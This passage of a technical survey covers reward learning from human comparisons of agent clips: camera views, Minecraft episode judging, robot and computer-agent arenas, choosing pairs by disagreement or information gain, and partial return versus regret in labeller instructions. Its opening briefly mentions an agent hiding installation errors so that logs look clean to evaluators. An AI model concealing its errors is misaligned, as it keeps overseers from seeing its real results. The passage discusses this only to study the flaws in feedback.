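A second camera at the side of the robot would show the gap between hand and object. Hovering would then look worth 0 and real attempts 0.5, so training would favour the real attempts. The extra view only has to separate outcomes that look the same but differ in value. More cameras wouldn't reveal the torque in a joint. They might not reveal a weak grip either, but a longer clip in which the hand lifts the object would show that.

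Without an extra view, an algorithm could try to correct for what people can't see. Lang and colleagues ask how far this could go if the algorithm knew the viewer's beliefs exactly. Some changes to the true rewards might cancel out in the viewer's average for every possible video, so they would never affect a choice. If there are no such changes, the labels determine the true total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant added to every total. Otherwise, no number of labels is enough to determine these totals.

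In the hidden-errors example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent tried to hide errors, so the labels give only an average value for the two cases. In the long-logs example, the labels are sufficient. Lang and colleagues tested learning that takes the viewer's beliefs into account in four settings where ordinary learning failed. It found the best behaviour in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck because the labels had not determined the answer.

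Lang and colleagues also prove that a small mistake about the viewer's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the learned rewards, provided that the labels are sufficient. This result is hard to apply to a crowd, because nobody knows what each worker believes about the unseen part of a clip, and workers will differ. Adding a camera is much simpler where possible. They also mention mixing many cheap judgements based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information. With a crowd, most workers could watch a single view while a few watched every available angle.

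### Whole episodes of Minecraft

Some failures can't be seen in a short clip from any camera angle because they depend on what happened minutes earlier. A person can catch them by watching the whole trajectory, but this takes much longer. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes 3,049 comparisons of whole episodes from the MineRL BASALT competition, in which AI agents attempt loosely defined tasks in the video game Minecraft. The judges were 65 Mechanical Turk workers who had completed at least 10,000 tasks, had an approval rate of at least 99% and had passed a short Minecraft quiz. They watched two videos side by side that began at the same point in the same world, and could choose left, right or a draw.

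| Task | Average length when people did the task | Average time to judge a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Make a waterfall and photograph it | 84 seconds | 296 seconds |
| Build a pen and put two animals in it | 119 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Build a house in the style of the village | 391 seconds | 375 seconds |

Milani and colleagues expected each comparison to take 15 minutes, but it took a little over five. The house task took people more than six times as long to perform as the cave task, yet judging it took only a quarter longer. For the 2017 clips, by contrast, judging time grew in line with length. Workers may have watched both videos at once, skipped through them or judged mainly by the finished house. The agents' videos may also have been shorter than the human ones, so the timings don't prove that anybody skimmed, but they make it doubtful that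 a typical worker watched two full-length house videos one after the other.

For each comparison, workers made an overall choice, answered several questions about the task and wrote at least 100 characters to justify their decision, which produced 27,905 separate judgements in total. The answers showed differences that the overall choice would have hidden. One agent came closer than the others to the human players' rate of making waterfalls, but it chose poor locations and took poor photographs.

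Minecraft videos show the world through the player's eyes, so the player controls the camera. The task rules required a player who built a house to turn around slowly at the end so that every wall and the roof came into view, and the waterfall task ended with a view of the waterfall. These displays take time and improve nothing in the game world, but without them a worker might never see the finished result. The task designers had in effect decided how much display was worthwhile, which is better than leaving that decision to an agent that benefits from looking good.

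The resulting ranking looks sensible. Two human experts came top by a wide margin, the competition's two best programs came next, and an agent that acted at random came last of the six that Milani and colleagues analysed in detail. This suggests that workers' choices, taken together, are informative when the agents differ a lot, but it doesn't show how reliable any single label is.

Training an agent on comparisons of whole episodes would be expensive. Milani and colleagues spent $14,849 on their comparisons, or about $4.87 each, including bonuses. At that price, the 5,500 labels that contractors gave for each Atari game would have cost about $27,000. They would also have taken nearly 500 hours, and each label would have been less precise. At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, an average human house-building episode has about 7,800 steps, compared with 25 in an Atari clip. If a worker prefers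 one house, the choice formula raises the score of all 7,800 steps, even those where the player walked the wrong way.

### Arenas for robots and computer-using agents

Since then, people have mainly used whole-task comparisons to rank systems rather than to train them. An arena is a service or network in which people give the same task to two anonymous AI systems and say which did better, contributing to a public ranking. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one for robot arms at seven universities. The evaluators were members of the research network with their own robots, not crowd workers watching clips. Each evaluator chose a task, ran two unidentified control programs in turn from closely matched starting positions, scored the progress of each, said which they preferred and explained why in writing.

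Watching a robot in person avoids many of the problems of watching it on camera. An evaluator can walk around the robot to check whether it is really holding the object, and can notice qualities that a progress score doesn't measure. Evaluators regularly gave both programs the same score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently.

The network collected 612 comparisons of seven programs, and about 100 were enough for a good ranking. Atreya and colleagues found that this ranking was closer to a thorough reference ranking than the results of a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks. But they built the reference from evaluators' scores for all seven programs on the arena's own tasks, so some of that advantage probably came from how the reference was made. They also found that the plain Bradley-Terry model lost accuracy because the tasks varied widely, and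 a task that is too easy or too hard for both programs does little to show which is better. Estimating task difficulty from the preferences improved the ranking. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes a newer arena, points out that RoboArena uses only one type of robot and that its free choice of tasks makes controlled experiments difficult.

Designers of arenas for computer-using agents have to decide how much of the agents' work to show. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where users judge agents on tasks they set themselves. According to the University of Waterloo's *New platform helps evaluate AI for complex computer use*, users choose an operating system and applications, watch two agents attempt the task at the same time and then rate them. In *BrowserArena* (2025), users see each agent's answer with an animated image of every step it took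 in the browser. Such an animation can make slow and fast agents look alike if it leaves out the time between actions.

*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) proposes showing judges the task, replays of both attempts and both final results. Judges can pick a side, declare a tie, call both unacceptable or abstain. The "both unacceptable" option is useful because a tie pulls the two ratings together whether both agents succeeded or both failed. Kovuru and Jannu work for the company behind CoArena, and none of their figures measure a working system, so the paper supports the design only by argument.

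For some products, watching is a poor substitute for trying them. A recording of a website doesn't show whether the buttons work unless somebody presses them. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents, all from users who spent one to ten minutes interacting with the sites before voting. Using a site is a much better basis for a choice than watching a clip, although users can still miss a security flaw after ten minutes of clicking.

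### What two seconds can say about a task of hours

The tasks given to agents keep getting longer. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. If an agent worked at the same pace, a two-second clip would show about 0.03% of its work on a task of median length.

Such a clip can still be useful for judging qualities that are visible at almost any moment, such as whether a robot moves smoothly or keeps clear of people. It can also help when progress reliably leads to success, as in Enduro. It is much less useful when the value of an action depends on something outside the clip. For example, an agent may be sorting files neatly in the wrong folder, and the choice formula will give it credit for the neat sorting.

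Showing the end of the task instead of a random moment solves part of this problem, because many tasks leave a result behind. Workers can judge a builder better from a few seconds of the finished house than from a few seconds of bricklaying. But a clip of the finished house doesn't show whether the builder knocked down a neighbour's wall to make room. Milani and colleagues asked workers whether each player had harmed the village, which workers could answer only by watching what happened before the tour.

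## Choosing which clips to compare

Two hundred clips make 19,900 pairs. At the contractors' pace of 3 to 5 seconds per answer, one person would need 17 to 28 hours to compare them all, and by then the agent would have produced thousands of new clips. A program therefore has to choose a few hundred pairs. It can waste an answer by picking a pair whose outcome the reward model already predicts, or a pair so evenly matched that the person can only guess.

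### Asking where reward models disagree

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each learned from its own random sample of the stored labels, in which some labels appeared several times and others not at all. The agent trained on the average of their scores. To choose pairs of clips, the program drew ten times as many candidates as people would see, and each reward model predicted which clip in each pair a person would prefer. The program then showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

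Suppose the three models predict a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a person picks clip 1. The variance is 0.107, so the program would probably show this pair. If all three predicted 50%, the variance would be zero and the program would skip the pair, even though every model predicts that the person is equally likely to pick either clip.

Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic labeller to compare choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing them at random. They ran each robot task five times with 700 labels and each Atari game three times with 5,500. Choosing by disagreement did worse on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation and said that a program should ideally estimate how useful each answer would be, which they left to future work.

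A program gave all the labels, so human confusion can't explain this result. Christiano and colleagues don't offer an explanation. One possibility is that three models are too few to measure uncertainty well. Another is that choosing clips the models disagree on favours strange ones, such as a robot tangled in a position it will never be in again. *SENIOR* (2025) describes a later method that takes clips from the agent's recent behaviour, so that the labels are relevant to what the agent is doing now.

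Disagreement has nevertheless remained a standard choice. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) compared its own system with three established ones, and used disagreement to select clips for those three because it performed best among the available selection methods.

### Pairs that people can't tell apart

The pair of clips that would teach an algorithm the most can be too similar for a person to compare. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its owner wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. One popular method picks the question expected to eliminate the most wrong hypotheses, so the robot splits the range in half and asks whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but hardly anybody could give one.

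Bıyık and colleagues also prove that this method, called volume removal, gives its highest possible score to a question that shows the same trajectory twice. The method works in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops at a different pair.

Choosing by disagreement has a similar bias. Suppose three reward models estimate the gap between the sums of two segments, with errors of −1, 0 and +1. If the true gap is 0, the choice formula turns their estimates into predictions of 27%, 50% and 73%. If the true gap is 4, the predictions are 95%, 98% and 99%. The models disagree far more about the evenly matched pair, even though their errors are the same size in both cases. Mu and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for any number of models, assuming that the errors are independent and equally large for all pairs. Real reward models probably make larger errors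 on unfamiliar behaviour, so choosing by disagreement must also select some pairs that are easy to judge.

Mu and colleagues then tested whether close pairs cause mistakes. They sorted pairs by the difference in true reward and labelled 60 pairs at each difference themselves, watching 1.5-second clips of simulated robots. Their labels matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. They knew the tasks well, so crowd workers would probably find close pairs at least as hard, but we can't tell from this test how much harder.

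### What 100 answers can buy

Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing questions by information gain, which takes the person's difficulty into account:

information gain = H(answer) − H(answer, given what the person wants)

H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The score's first term is high when the reward model can't predict the answer, and the second, which is subtracted, is high when the person would hesitate even though they know what they want. Two identical clips score 1 − 1 = 0, so this method never prefers them.

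This table uses the example of a budget of 100 answers for teaching a robot to walk. Its percentages are invented, but the information is calculated from the formula.

| Pair of clips | Reward model's confidence in its prediction | Chance that the person answers correctly | Bits per answer | Bits from 100 answers | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: standing or lying on the ground | 99% | 100% | 0.08 | 8 | 0 |
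| Informative: crawling forward or standing still | 50% | 90% | 0.53 | 53 | 10 |
| Near-identical: walking at 1.00 or 1.01 metres per second | 50% | 55% | 0.007 | 0.7 | 45 |

One informative answer is worth about seven easy ones or more than 70 near-identical ones. The totals hold only if every pair adds new information. After a few dozen answers about crawling, the reward model would predict the rest, and those pairs would become easy.

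How useful a pair of clips is depends on when the program asks a person to compare them. At the start of training, the reward model cannot yet predict whether standing is better than lying down. The first answer about that pair provides a full bit of information, the most a two-way choice can provide, and the person is very unlikely to get it wrong. But it is a mistake to keep asking about such pairs. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot trained only on obvious comparisons learns to stand still, because no comparison has shown that moving forward is better. The paper recommends adding less obvious pairs, such as crawling forward against lying still.

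The 45 wrong labels from near-identical pairs do less harm than you might expect from that many errors, because the choice formula already predicts nearly random answers when two sums are close. The main loss is the money spent on them. Workers who can answer "tie" or "can't tell" will often do that instead of guessing, but a tie adds little if the reward model already rates the two clips about equal.

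In experiments by Bıyık and colleagues, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal, in simulated tasks and with a real robot. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), gave each participant 15 questions from each method. It reports faster learning with information gain and fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and stop asking when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. That would suit a paid crowd, but someone would have to decide how much money each bit of information is worth.

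The calculation requires a good estimate of how often people will get each pair right. Bıyık and colleagues could use the choice formula for this because their reward was a weighted sum of a few chosen features. The estimate is harder to make with a large neural network that works from pixels. Accuracy varies between people too, so some algorithms also choose which worker to ask.

### Finding or creating clearer differences

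A program can look for pairs that differ more. *SENIOR*, for example, favours clips in which the robots move in clearly different ways. The order in which people see the pairs can matter too, and FARPLS, a labelling interface for robot trajectories, also arranges that order.

S-EPOA starts earlier. Before anybody labels anything, the agent practises a range of "skills" and earns reward for making each one recognisably different from the others. The program then scores each candidate pair:

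score = (1 + D) × (1 + V)

D is the estimated difference in reward between the skills that produced the two clips, and V is the disagreement among the reward models. The program rescales both to run from 0 to 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but no estimated difference in reward scores 2. A pair with a D of 0.8 and a V of 0.5 scores 2.7, so the program would show that pair first.

Mu and colleagues checked the pairs with a synthetic labeller that guessed whenever the trajectories behind the two clips were too close in total reward. The new score raised the share of pairs the labeller could tell apart, but it still guessed on more than half the pairs in every task. The share rose from 33% to 48% for a running Half-Cheetah and from 24% to 46% for a two-legged runner. For a four-legged robot, it rose only from 36% to 38% when walking and from 25% to 29% when running.

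They also labelled pairs themselves, 20 from each of three runs per method, and their labels matched the true reward more often on the pairs S-EPOA had chosen. This is weak evidence, because they don't mention hiding which method had chosen each pair. In *STAIR* (2025), the researchers also did the labelling, but they shuffled the pairs so that they couldn't tell which algorithm had picked them. *STAIR* deals with a different kind of hard pair, in which the clips come from different stages of a task. If one robot arm is reaching for a door handle and the other is already pulling the door open, a worker may not know how to weigh a good reach against a clumsy pull.

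When an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, the program can't add new skills and has to find clear pairs among the clips it has. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this using the answers in which the labeller said two clips were too similar to compare. A neural network places each clip at a point in an abstract space. Training moves two clips closer together if the labeller couldn't compare them and further apart if the labeller could. The program then favours pairs at distances where clear answers have been common, and uses disagreement to choose among those that remain. In tests with a synthetic labeller that skipped close pairs, a robot arm learned to turn a dial in 78% of attempts, compared with 57% for the best rival method. On a peg-insertion task, the success rates were nearly the same, at 24% and 22%.

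### DAPPER and clips from different policies

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) blame the shortage of clear pairs on the way the agent learns. In the usual loop, each policy is a small adjustment of the one before, so the agent keeps producing similar behaviour. DAPPER instead trains a new policy from scratch every time it refits the reward model, and keeps the old ones. Each pair then compares a clip from the newest policy with one from an older policy.

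Two versions of a gait can look different and still be hard to choose between, for instance if one robot crouches too low and the other stands too high. DAPPER therefore trains a second network, a discriminator, to predict from past answers whether a person will be able to choose, and uses these predictions to pick the older policy for each pair. The agent is also rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator predicts people will be able to compare with earlier policies, and this counts for 60% of its total reward.

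Kadokawa and colleagues tested how well five people could make such judgements, but don't describe the participants' backgrounds. Each participant answered the same 105 questions in a random order. The screen showed a reference video of a four-legged robot walking in the target posture, with two other videos below it. Participants had to choose which of the two was closer to the reference in body height and tilt, or click "Can't decide". They took about 7 seconds per answer on average.

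For each pair, the researchers measured how far each robot was from the target posture and took the difference between the two distances. When this difference was small, participants couldn't decide on about 60% of pairs. Above 0.4, they could always decide. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and always right above 0.3. So 100 questions about pairs with the smallest differences would produce about 40 labels, at least 32 of them correct, while 100 questions about pairs with the largest differences would produce 100 correct labels.

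But 0.4 is a big difference, almost as big as the 0.42 between a robot in the exact target posture and one that stands 16 centimetres too low and tilts by 4 degrees. The participants also had a reference video to check against, which crowd workers usually don't have. Workers judging from a written goal instead would probably be undecided more often.

Kadokawa and colleagues used the five participants' answers to set the thresholds for a synthetic labeller, and this labeller, not the participants, labelled the pairs in the training tests. They also tried a vision-language model as a labeller. With the synthetic labeller, DAPPER needed about a tenth as many queries as earlier methods. It still did better than they did when the labeller could tell every pair apart, so some of the advantage must come from the greater variety of behaviour rather than from easier questions.

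DAPPER also needed more queries when the program chose too many of the pairs that the discriminator rated easiest, because the questions became less varied. This fits the budget example, in which the reward model soon learns nothing more from easy pairs.

Training a new policy for every ten questions took 12 to 13 minutes each time. The whole process still finished sooner than the standard loop in these tests, but a crowd worker wouldn't wait 12 minutes for the next ten pairs. A researcher would have to recruit workers for each batch or run several tasks at the same time.

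### Comparing groups of clips

Kompatscher and colleagues let the person help choose which clips to compare. Their interface shows all the clips from a round of training as segments of a circular chart. An algorithm groups clips with similar movements. The innermost ring holds single clips, and the rings outside it hold larger and larger groups. Grey lines connect clips on which the reward models disagree, as suggestions for what to compare next. Coloured lines mark the comparisons the person has already made. The researchers left the predicted rewards out of the chart because they might influence the person's choices.

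The person clicks on two groups, watches the videos, removes any that don't belong or moves them to the other group, and says which group is better. If the groups have five and eight clips, the program turns this one decision into eight labelled pairs, with every clip in at least one of them. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried making every possible pair, which would be 40 in this example, but the agent often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

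The researchers compared the group interface with ordinary clip comparison in a laboratory study of ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work and had at least a year's experience. Everyone used both tools, and the researchers balanced which came first. After half an hour of training, each participant spent seven three-minute rounds with each tool, teaching the Hopper to move to the right. The reward model and the agent trained for about two minutes between rounds. With the group interface, the researchers asked participants to follow the program's suggestions two-thirds of the time.

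| | One pair at a time | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the same time | – | 86.7% more on average |
| Labels that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |
| Sessions that produced the better agent | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The difference in reward was not statistically significant. Participants rated the group interface more efficient and more useful but harder to use, and one who got excellent results with it still called it more mentally demanding.

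The 86.7% overstates the gain in information, because one decision about two groups produces several labels that all depend on the same judgement. A simulation by Kompatscher and colleagues supports this. With each method limited to the same number of labels, agents did significantly worse when simulated users compared groups chosen by the program than when they compared ordinary pairs. When the simulated users chose the groups themselves, the agents did better than with ordinary pairs, but not significantly so. Without the limit on labels, choosing the groups gave a 69% advantage in normalised reward. But the simulated users used the true rewards to choose groups that covered everything from terrible to excellent behaviour, and a real person can only estimate that range by watching the clips.

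The study doesn't show whether crowd workers could use the interface. At Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour, half an hour of training would cost $4 per worker before they labelled anything. That might be worthwhile for a small group who come back every day, but not for someone who labels for only ten minutes. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend focused, well-trained users and fewer than 200 clips per round.

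## What the worker is asked and taught

Two careful workers can watch the same pair of clips and choose differently, because "Which is better?" has more than one meaning. Suppose one clip shows a footballer who hesitates in front of an empty goal before scoring, and the other shows a perfect pass in midfield. A worker who judges by results will pick the goal, while one who judges the quality of play will pick the pass. Neither has made a mistake, but the algorithm treats both labels as evidence about sums of rewards, so it misinterprets one of them.

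### Partial return and regret

The usual choice formula assumes that people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead compare regret, which is how far a segment's actions fall short of the best available.

To calculate regret, let V(s) be the total reward that an agent would collect from situation s onwards if it always took the best action. In an environment without chance events,

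regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V(start) is the best total the agent could have reached when the segment began. The part in brackets is the best total it can still reach when the segment ends, including the rewards it has already collected. Regret is zero if every action was the best available, and each mistake adds to it. The preference model keeps the same form as before, with minus the regret in place of the sum of rewards:

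P₁ = exp(−regret₁) / (exp(−regret₁) + exp(−regret₂))

In a simple example, an agent moves around a grid one square at a time. It loses 1 point for each move, except the move into the goal, which earns 50 points and ends the run. Clip A starts ten moves from the goal and shows the agent taking three steps straight towards it. Clip B starts beside the goal and shows the agent stepping away, stepping back and then entering the goal.

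| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, +50 |
| Partial return | −3 | 48 |
| V(start) | 41 | 50 |
| V(end) | 44 | 0 |
| Regret | 41 − (−3 + 44) = 0 | 50 − (48 + 0) = 2 |

If people compare partial returns, the gap is 51 and almost everyone should pick clip B, but if they compare regret, 88% should pick clip A. If a worker picks clip A because the agent headed straight for the goal, an algorithm based on partial return will raise the scores of three ordinary moves and lower the score for entering the goal.

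Partial return also ignores where the agent is heading. Moving three steps away from the goal gives a partial return of −3, the same as moving three steps towards it, even though moving away has a regret of 6. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. It has not been penalised yet, so its partial return is higher than that of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped.

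When chance plays a part, "better" can have a third meaning. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it is the right decision. In such cases, regret compares the average result of each action with that of the best action. The gamble therefore has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. A person might instead judge how much the agent's prospects improved, counting luck. This quantity is the change in expected return:

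change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

It is +10.5 for a win and −10.5 for a loss. Without chance events, it equals minus the regret, so the two give the same predictions.

Knox and colleagues use a gamble like this to show that labels based on partial return can fail to determine which behaviour is best. Workers who always pick the clip with the higher partial return rank a win above playing safe and playing safe above a loss. They would give the same ranking if a win paid only 9, even though the agent should then refuse the gamble, so no number of these labels would distinguish the two cases. Mistakes help if workers make them more often when two rewards are close, because the error rate then indicates how close the rewards are. Knox and colleagues prove that labels based on regret always determine the best behaviour, with or without mistakes, given unlimited labels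 for every possible pair of clips.

### Which meaning people use

Knox and colleagues then tested both models on answers from Mechanical Turk workers, who judged pairs of routes taken by a delivery van on a 10 × 10 map. The instructions said that the van should make as much money as possible and gave its gains and losses in dollars. A move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin added $1, and a roadblock cost another $1. Reaching the destination paid $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Workers drove the van themselves on practice maps before they judged 40 to 50 pairs each. After the researchers removed workers who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

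Regret predicted the answers modestly better than partial return, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. A loss of 0.57 is roughly what a model would get by assigning 57% probability to whatever the worker chose, and 0.62 corresponds to about 54%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because each answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model.

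Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, workers still tended to favour the route that left the van better placed, with correlations of at least 0.3. If they had compared only partial returns, nothing else about these pairs should have affected their choices. I put more weight on this result than on the difference in loss, because it directly tests the assumption behind partial return.

When the researchers trained on sets of 181 or more labels, both models led to near-perfect driving by the van. With sets of 18 to 91 labels, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had also helped the partial return model by adding pairs in which one route ended early. Clips of equal length can't show whether each move brings a small penalty or a small reward, and a van rewarded for every move does best by never arriving. Without the added pairs, the partial return model produced driving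 worse than random.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues tested this fairly, by designing a map on which bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find. But their workers knew every cost and had driven the van, whereas a worker watching an unfamiliar robot may not know what its best action would have been. The regret model is also slower to train, because the algorithm must estimate the best possible behaviour under each reward function it considers.

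If people do judge by regret, the 2017 method worked well despite wrongly assuming that they judge by partial return. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result that may explain why. When people answer by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, the learned scores in effect measure how much each action loses. The best action in any situation scores 0 and every other action scores less. An agent that maximises these scores can still behave well, even though they aren't the intended rewards.

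### The instructions of 2017

The instructions Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors strongly favoured judging clips by partial return. For both robots and games, the main rule was to "select the one in which better things happen". The robot instructions added, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." A contractor who followed these rules in the grid example would pick clip B, because the agent reaches the goal.

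Each task also had its own guide. For the Hopper, the first priority was for the middle of the robot to move to the right, and moving left was worse than standing still. Height mattered only if the two robots had done about equally well at moving right. This kind of ranking is easy for a person to apply, and the researchers don't have to decide how many centimetres of height are worth one centimetre of progress. The game guides were looser. In BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was "good" and getting shot was "very bad", which left contractors to decide how many ships would make up for one death.

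Contractors also had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it, because short clips often don't make clear what a game is about. Playing gave them some idea of what a good move looks like, and it took little time compared with the hours some of them spent labelling.

The Enduro labels and the later study by Ibarz and colleagues showed that contractors didn't always judge only what happened in the clip. The van experiment suggests this is because people naturally consider where an agent is heading, and a sentence of instructions may not be enough to stop them.

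### Teaching workers to apply a rule

Researchers can try to bring people's answers closer to the preference model instead of changing the model to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery van. In one experiment they displayed the relevant scores beside each route, which requires already knowing the true reward. They also tested training the workers and rewording the question, which a researcher could do without knowing the true reward.

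The training experiment used fluent English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific and assigned at random to three groups of 10. Anyone who failed a comprehension test was replaced. Everyone learned the van's rewards and drove the van on practice maps. One group then learned to calculate partial return, which was called the "score so far". Another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus V(end). This score ranks the two routes in a pair the same way regret does, because both routes started from the same square. The control group learned neither rule for choosing between routes.

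Workers in the two trained groups practised on 18 pairs. They judged six without guidance, saw a worked example, and judged six more with feedback. The researchers then told them which reasoning to avoid. For example, workers learning partial return were told not to pick a route because the van looked likely to earn more later. The workers then judged the final six with feedback. After the training, each group labelled the same 500 pairs, 50 per worker, on a map they hadn't practised on. Most routes were three moves long.

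In a second version, also with 10 workers per group, workers received the same training but labelled a different task. They judged a spaceship travelling to Earth, with new penalties for empty space and asteroid fields. This is closer to real use, where researchers don't know the reward for the task being labelled and so can't train workers on that task. The table shows how often workers' choices matched the rule.

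| Labelling task | Rule taught | Match in control group | Match after training | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery van | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Delivery van | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Spaceship | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Spaceship | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |

The control groups' answers matched regret much more often than partial return, which agrees with the earlier study, so these groups had less to learn from training in regret. The training clearly changed how people answered, but it isn't certain how much came from the lessons, because the trained groups also saw a different question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?" The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?"

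Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that training in regret failed on the spaceship task because learning a hard calculation and then a second task tired the workers. The survey only partly supports this. Workers trained in regret found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return, but their average rating was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The gap in confidence was larger. The regret group rated their ability to work out the score at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the partial return group. The regret group may have found the calculation too difficult on an unfamiliar map.

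Labels that matched a preference model more closely didn't always produce a better agent. On the van task, labels from workers trained in regret led to near-perfect driving more often than the control group's labels. Labels from workers trained in partial return did worse than the control group's because too few pairs showed one route ending early. Results improved when the researchers added 50 such pairs with synthetic labels. Training workers to follow a preference model can't supply information missing from both the model and the clips. On the spaceship task, both kinds of training led to better driving, even though training in regret hadn't made the labels match regret any more closely.

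Training also makes each label more expensive. The researchers paid $7.50 for the van session with training and $3.75 for a session without it, which took about half as long. For 50 labels, that is 15 cents per label with training and 7.5 cents without, before platform fees.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question costs nothing extra. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave three groups of nine workers the same introduction to the van and the same pairs, but asked each group a different question. The control question was again "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers chose the other two by voting among themselves on candidates, so no trial had shown that workers understood the wording as intended.

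They then repeated the test with 10 workers per group on a map with chance events. A van that entered a tunnel came out of another tunnel chosen at random. This was worth the risk far from the destination, where the van had little to lose, but not close to it. Here the researchers compared regret with the change in expected return.

| Map | Question | Intended meaning | Match in control group | Match with new question |
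|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance events | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| No chance events | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Random tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| Random tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |

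Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect in the intended direction. On both maps, the question about decision-making moved the match the wrong way but slightly improved the other measure, cross-entropy loss. None of these changes was significant, so it is safest to conclude that the decision-making question had no reliable effect.

The question about which path workers would "prefer to start with" was meant to make them consider where the van ended up, including the effect of luck. It didn't bring answers significantly closer to the change in expected return but, measured by the loss, it did bring them significantly closer to regret. This unexpected result may be partly due to the wording, since "to start with" can also mean "at first".

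These tests count hundreds of labels as separate pieces of evidence, but each group contained only nine or ten people, so one worker who reads a question in an unusual way can shift 50 labels at once. A jump from 54% to 76% after training is unlikely to come from one or two unusual workers, but smaller effects, such as a rise from 55% to 65% among nine people, need repeating with a larger group.

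The new questions still seemed to help the van. On the map without chance events, labels from both questions led to near-perfect driving more often than labels from the control question. With the tunnels, the "prefer to start with" question helped, while the decision-making question helped only with larger sets of labels. The researchers judged these differences by comparing graphs, without a statistical test.

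Asking workers about immediate outcomes is an easy change, and some evidence supports it when the researcher's algorithm assumes partial return. If the algorithm assumes regret instead, the plain question seems to work about as well as one worded specifically for regret.

### Equal, can't tell and much better

The wording also determines when "same" is the right answer. If one van takes three steps towards its destination and another takes three steps away from it, their immediate outcomes are equal even though the first van's decision is better.

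Both van studies offered "same" and "can't tell" as well as the two routes, similar to the four buttons used in 2017. Because "same" counts as half a vote for each clip, ten workers who all say that two clips are equal have the same effect on the reward model as five who pick the left clip and five who pick the right. The first group agrees and the second is evenly split, so a researcher should keep the original answers even if the algorithm can't use the difference.

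"Can't tell" means that the worker didn't understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate. The 2017 instructions for Atari discouraged it "unless you truly are confused". Both van studies dropped these answers, as the 2017 study did. In the training experiment, the control group answered "can't tell" 27 times out of 500, workers trained in partial return three times, and those trained in regret nine times. A clear rule seems to reduce doubt, although it may also lead people to answer when they should hesitate.

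Dropping 27 "can't tell" answers out of 500 wastes little money, but it discards evidence of which behaviour workers find hard to judge. The remaining pairs are easier than the full set workers saw, so any measure of accuracy will be overstated. The reward model also gets no labels for behaviour that confuses everybody. If it happens to score such behaviour highly, training will produce more of it, workers will keep clicking "can't tell", and no label will bring the score down. A researcher could instead show the pair again with a longer clip or another camera angle, or use the answers to choose clearer pairs, as CLARIFY does.

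None of these studies asked how strongly a worker preferred a clip. The loss formula could handle such answers. A program might record "slightly better" as weights of 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0. The loss would then be lowest when the two sums differed by about 1.1, whereas with a full vote a larger gap always lowers the loss. But workers may mean different things by "slightly", which also makes numerical ratings unreliable. If a question can be read in two ways, the strength of the preference also depends on the reading. In the grid example, clip B is far better for its outcome, and clip A is only a little better for its decisions.

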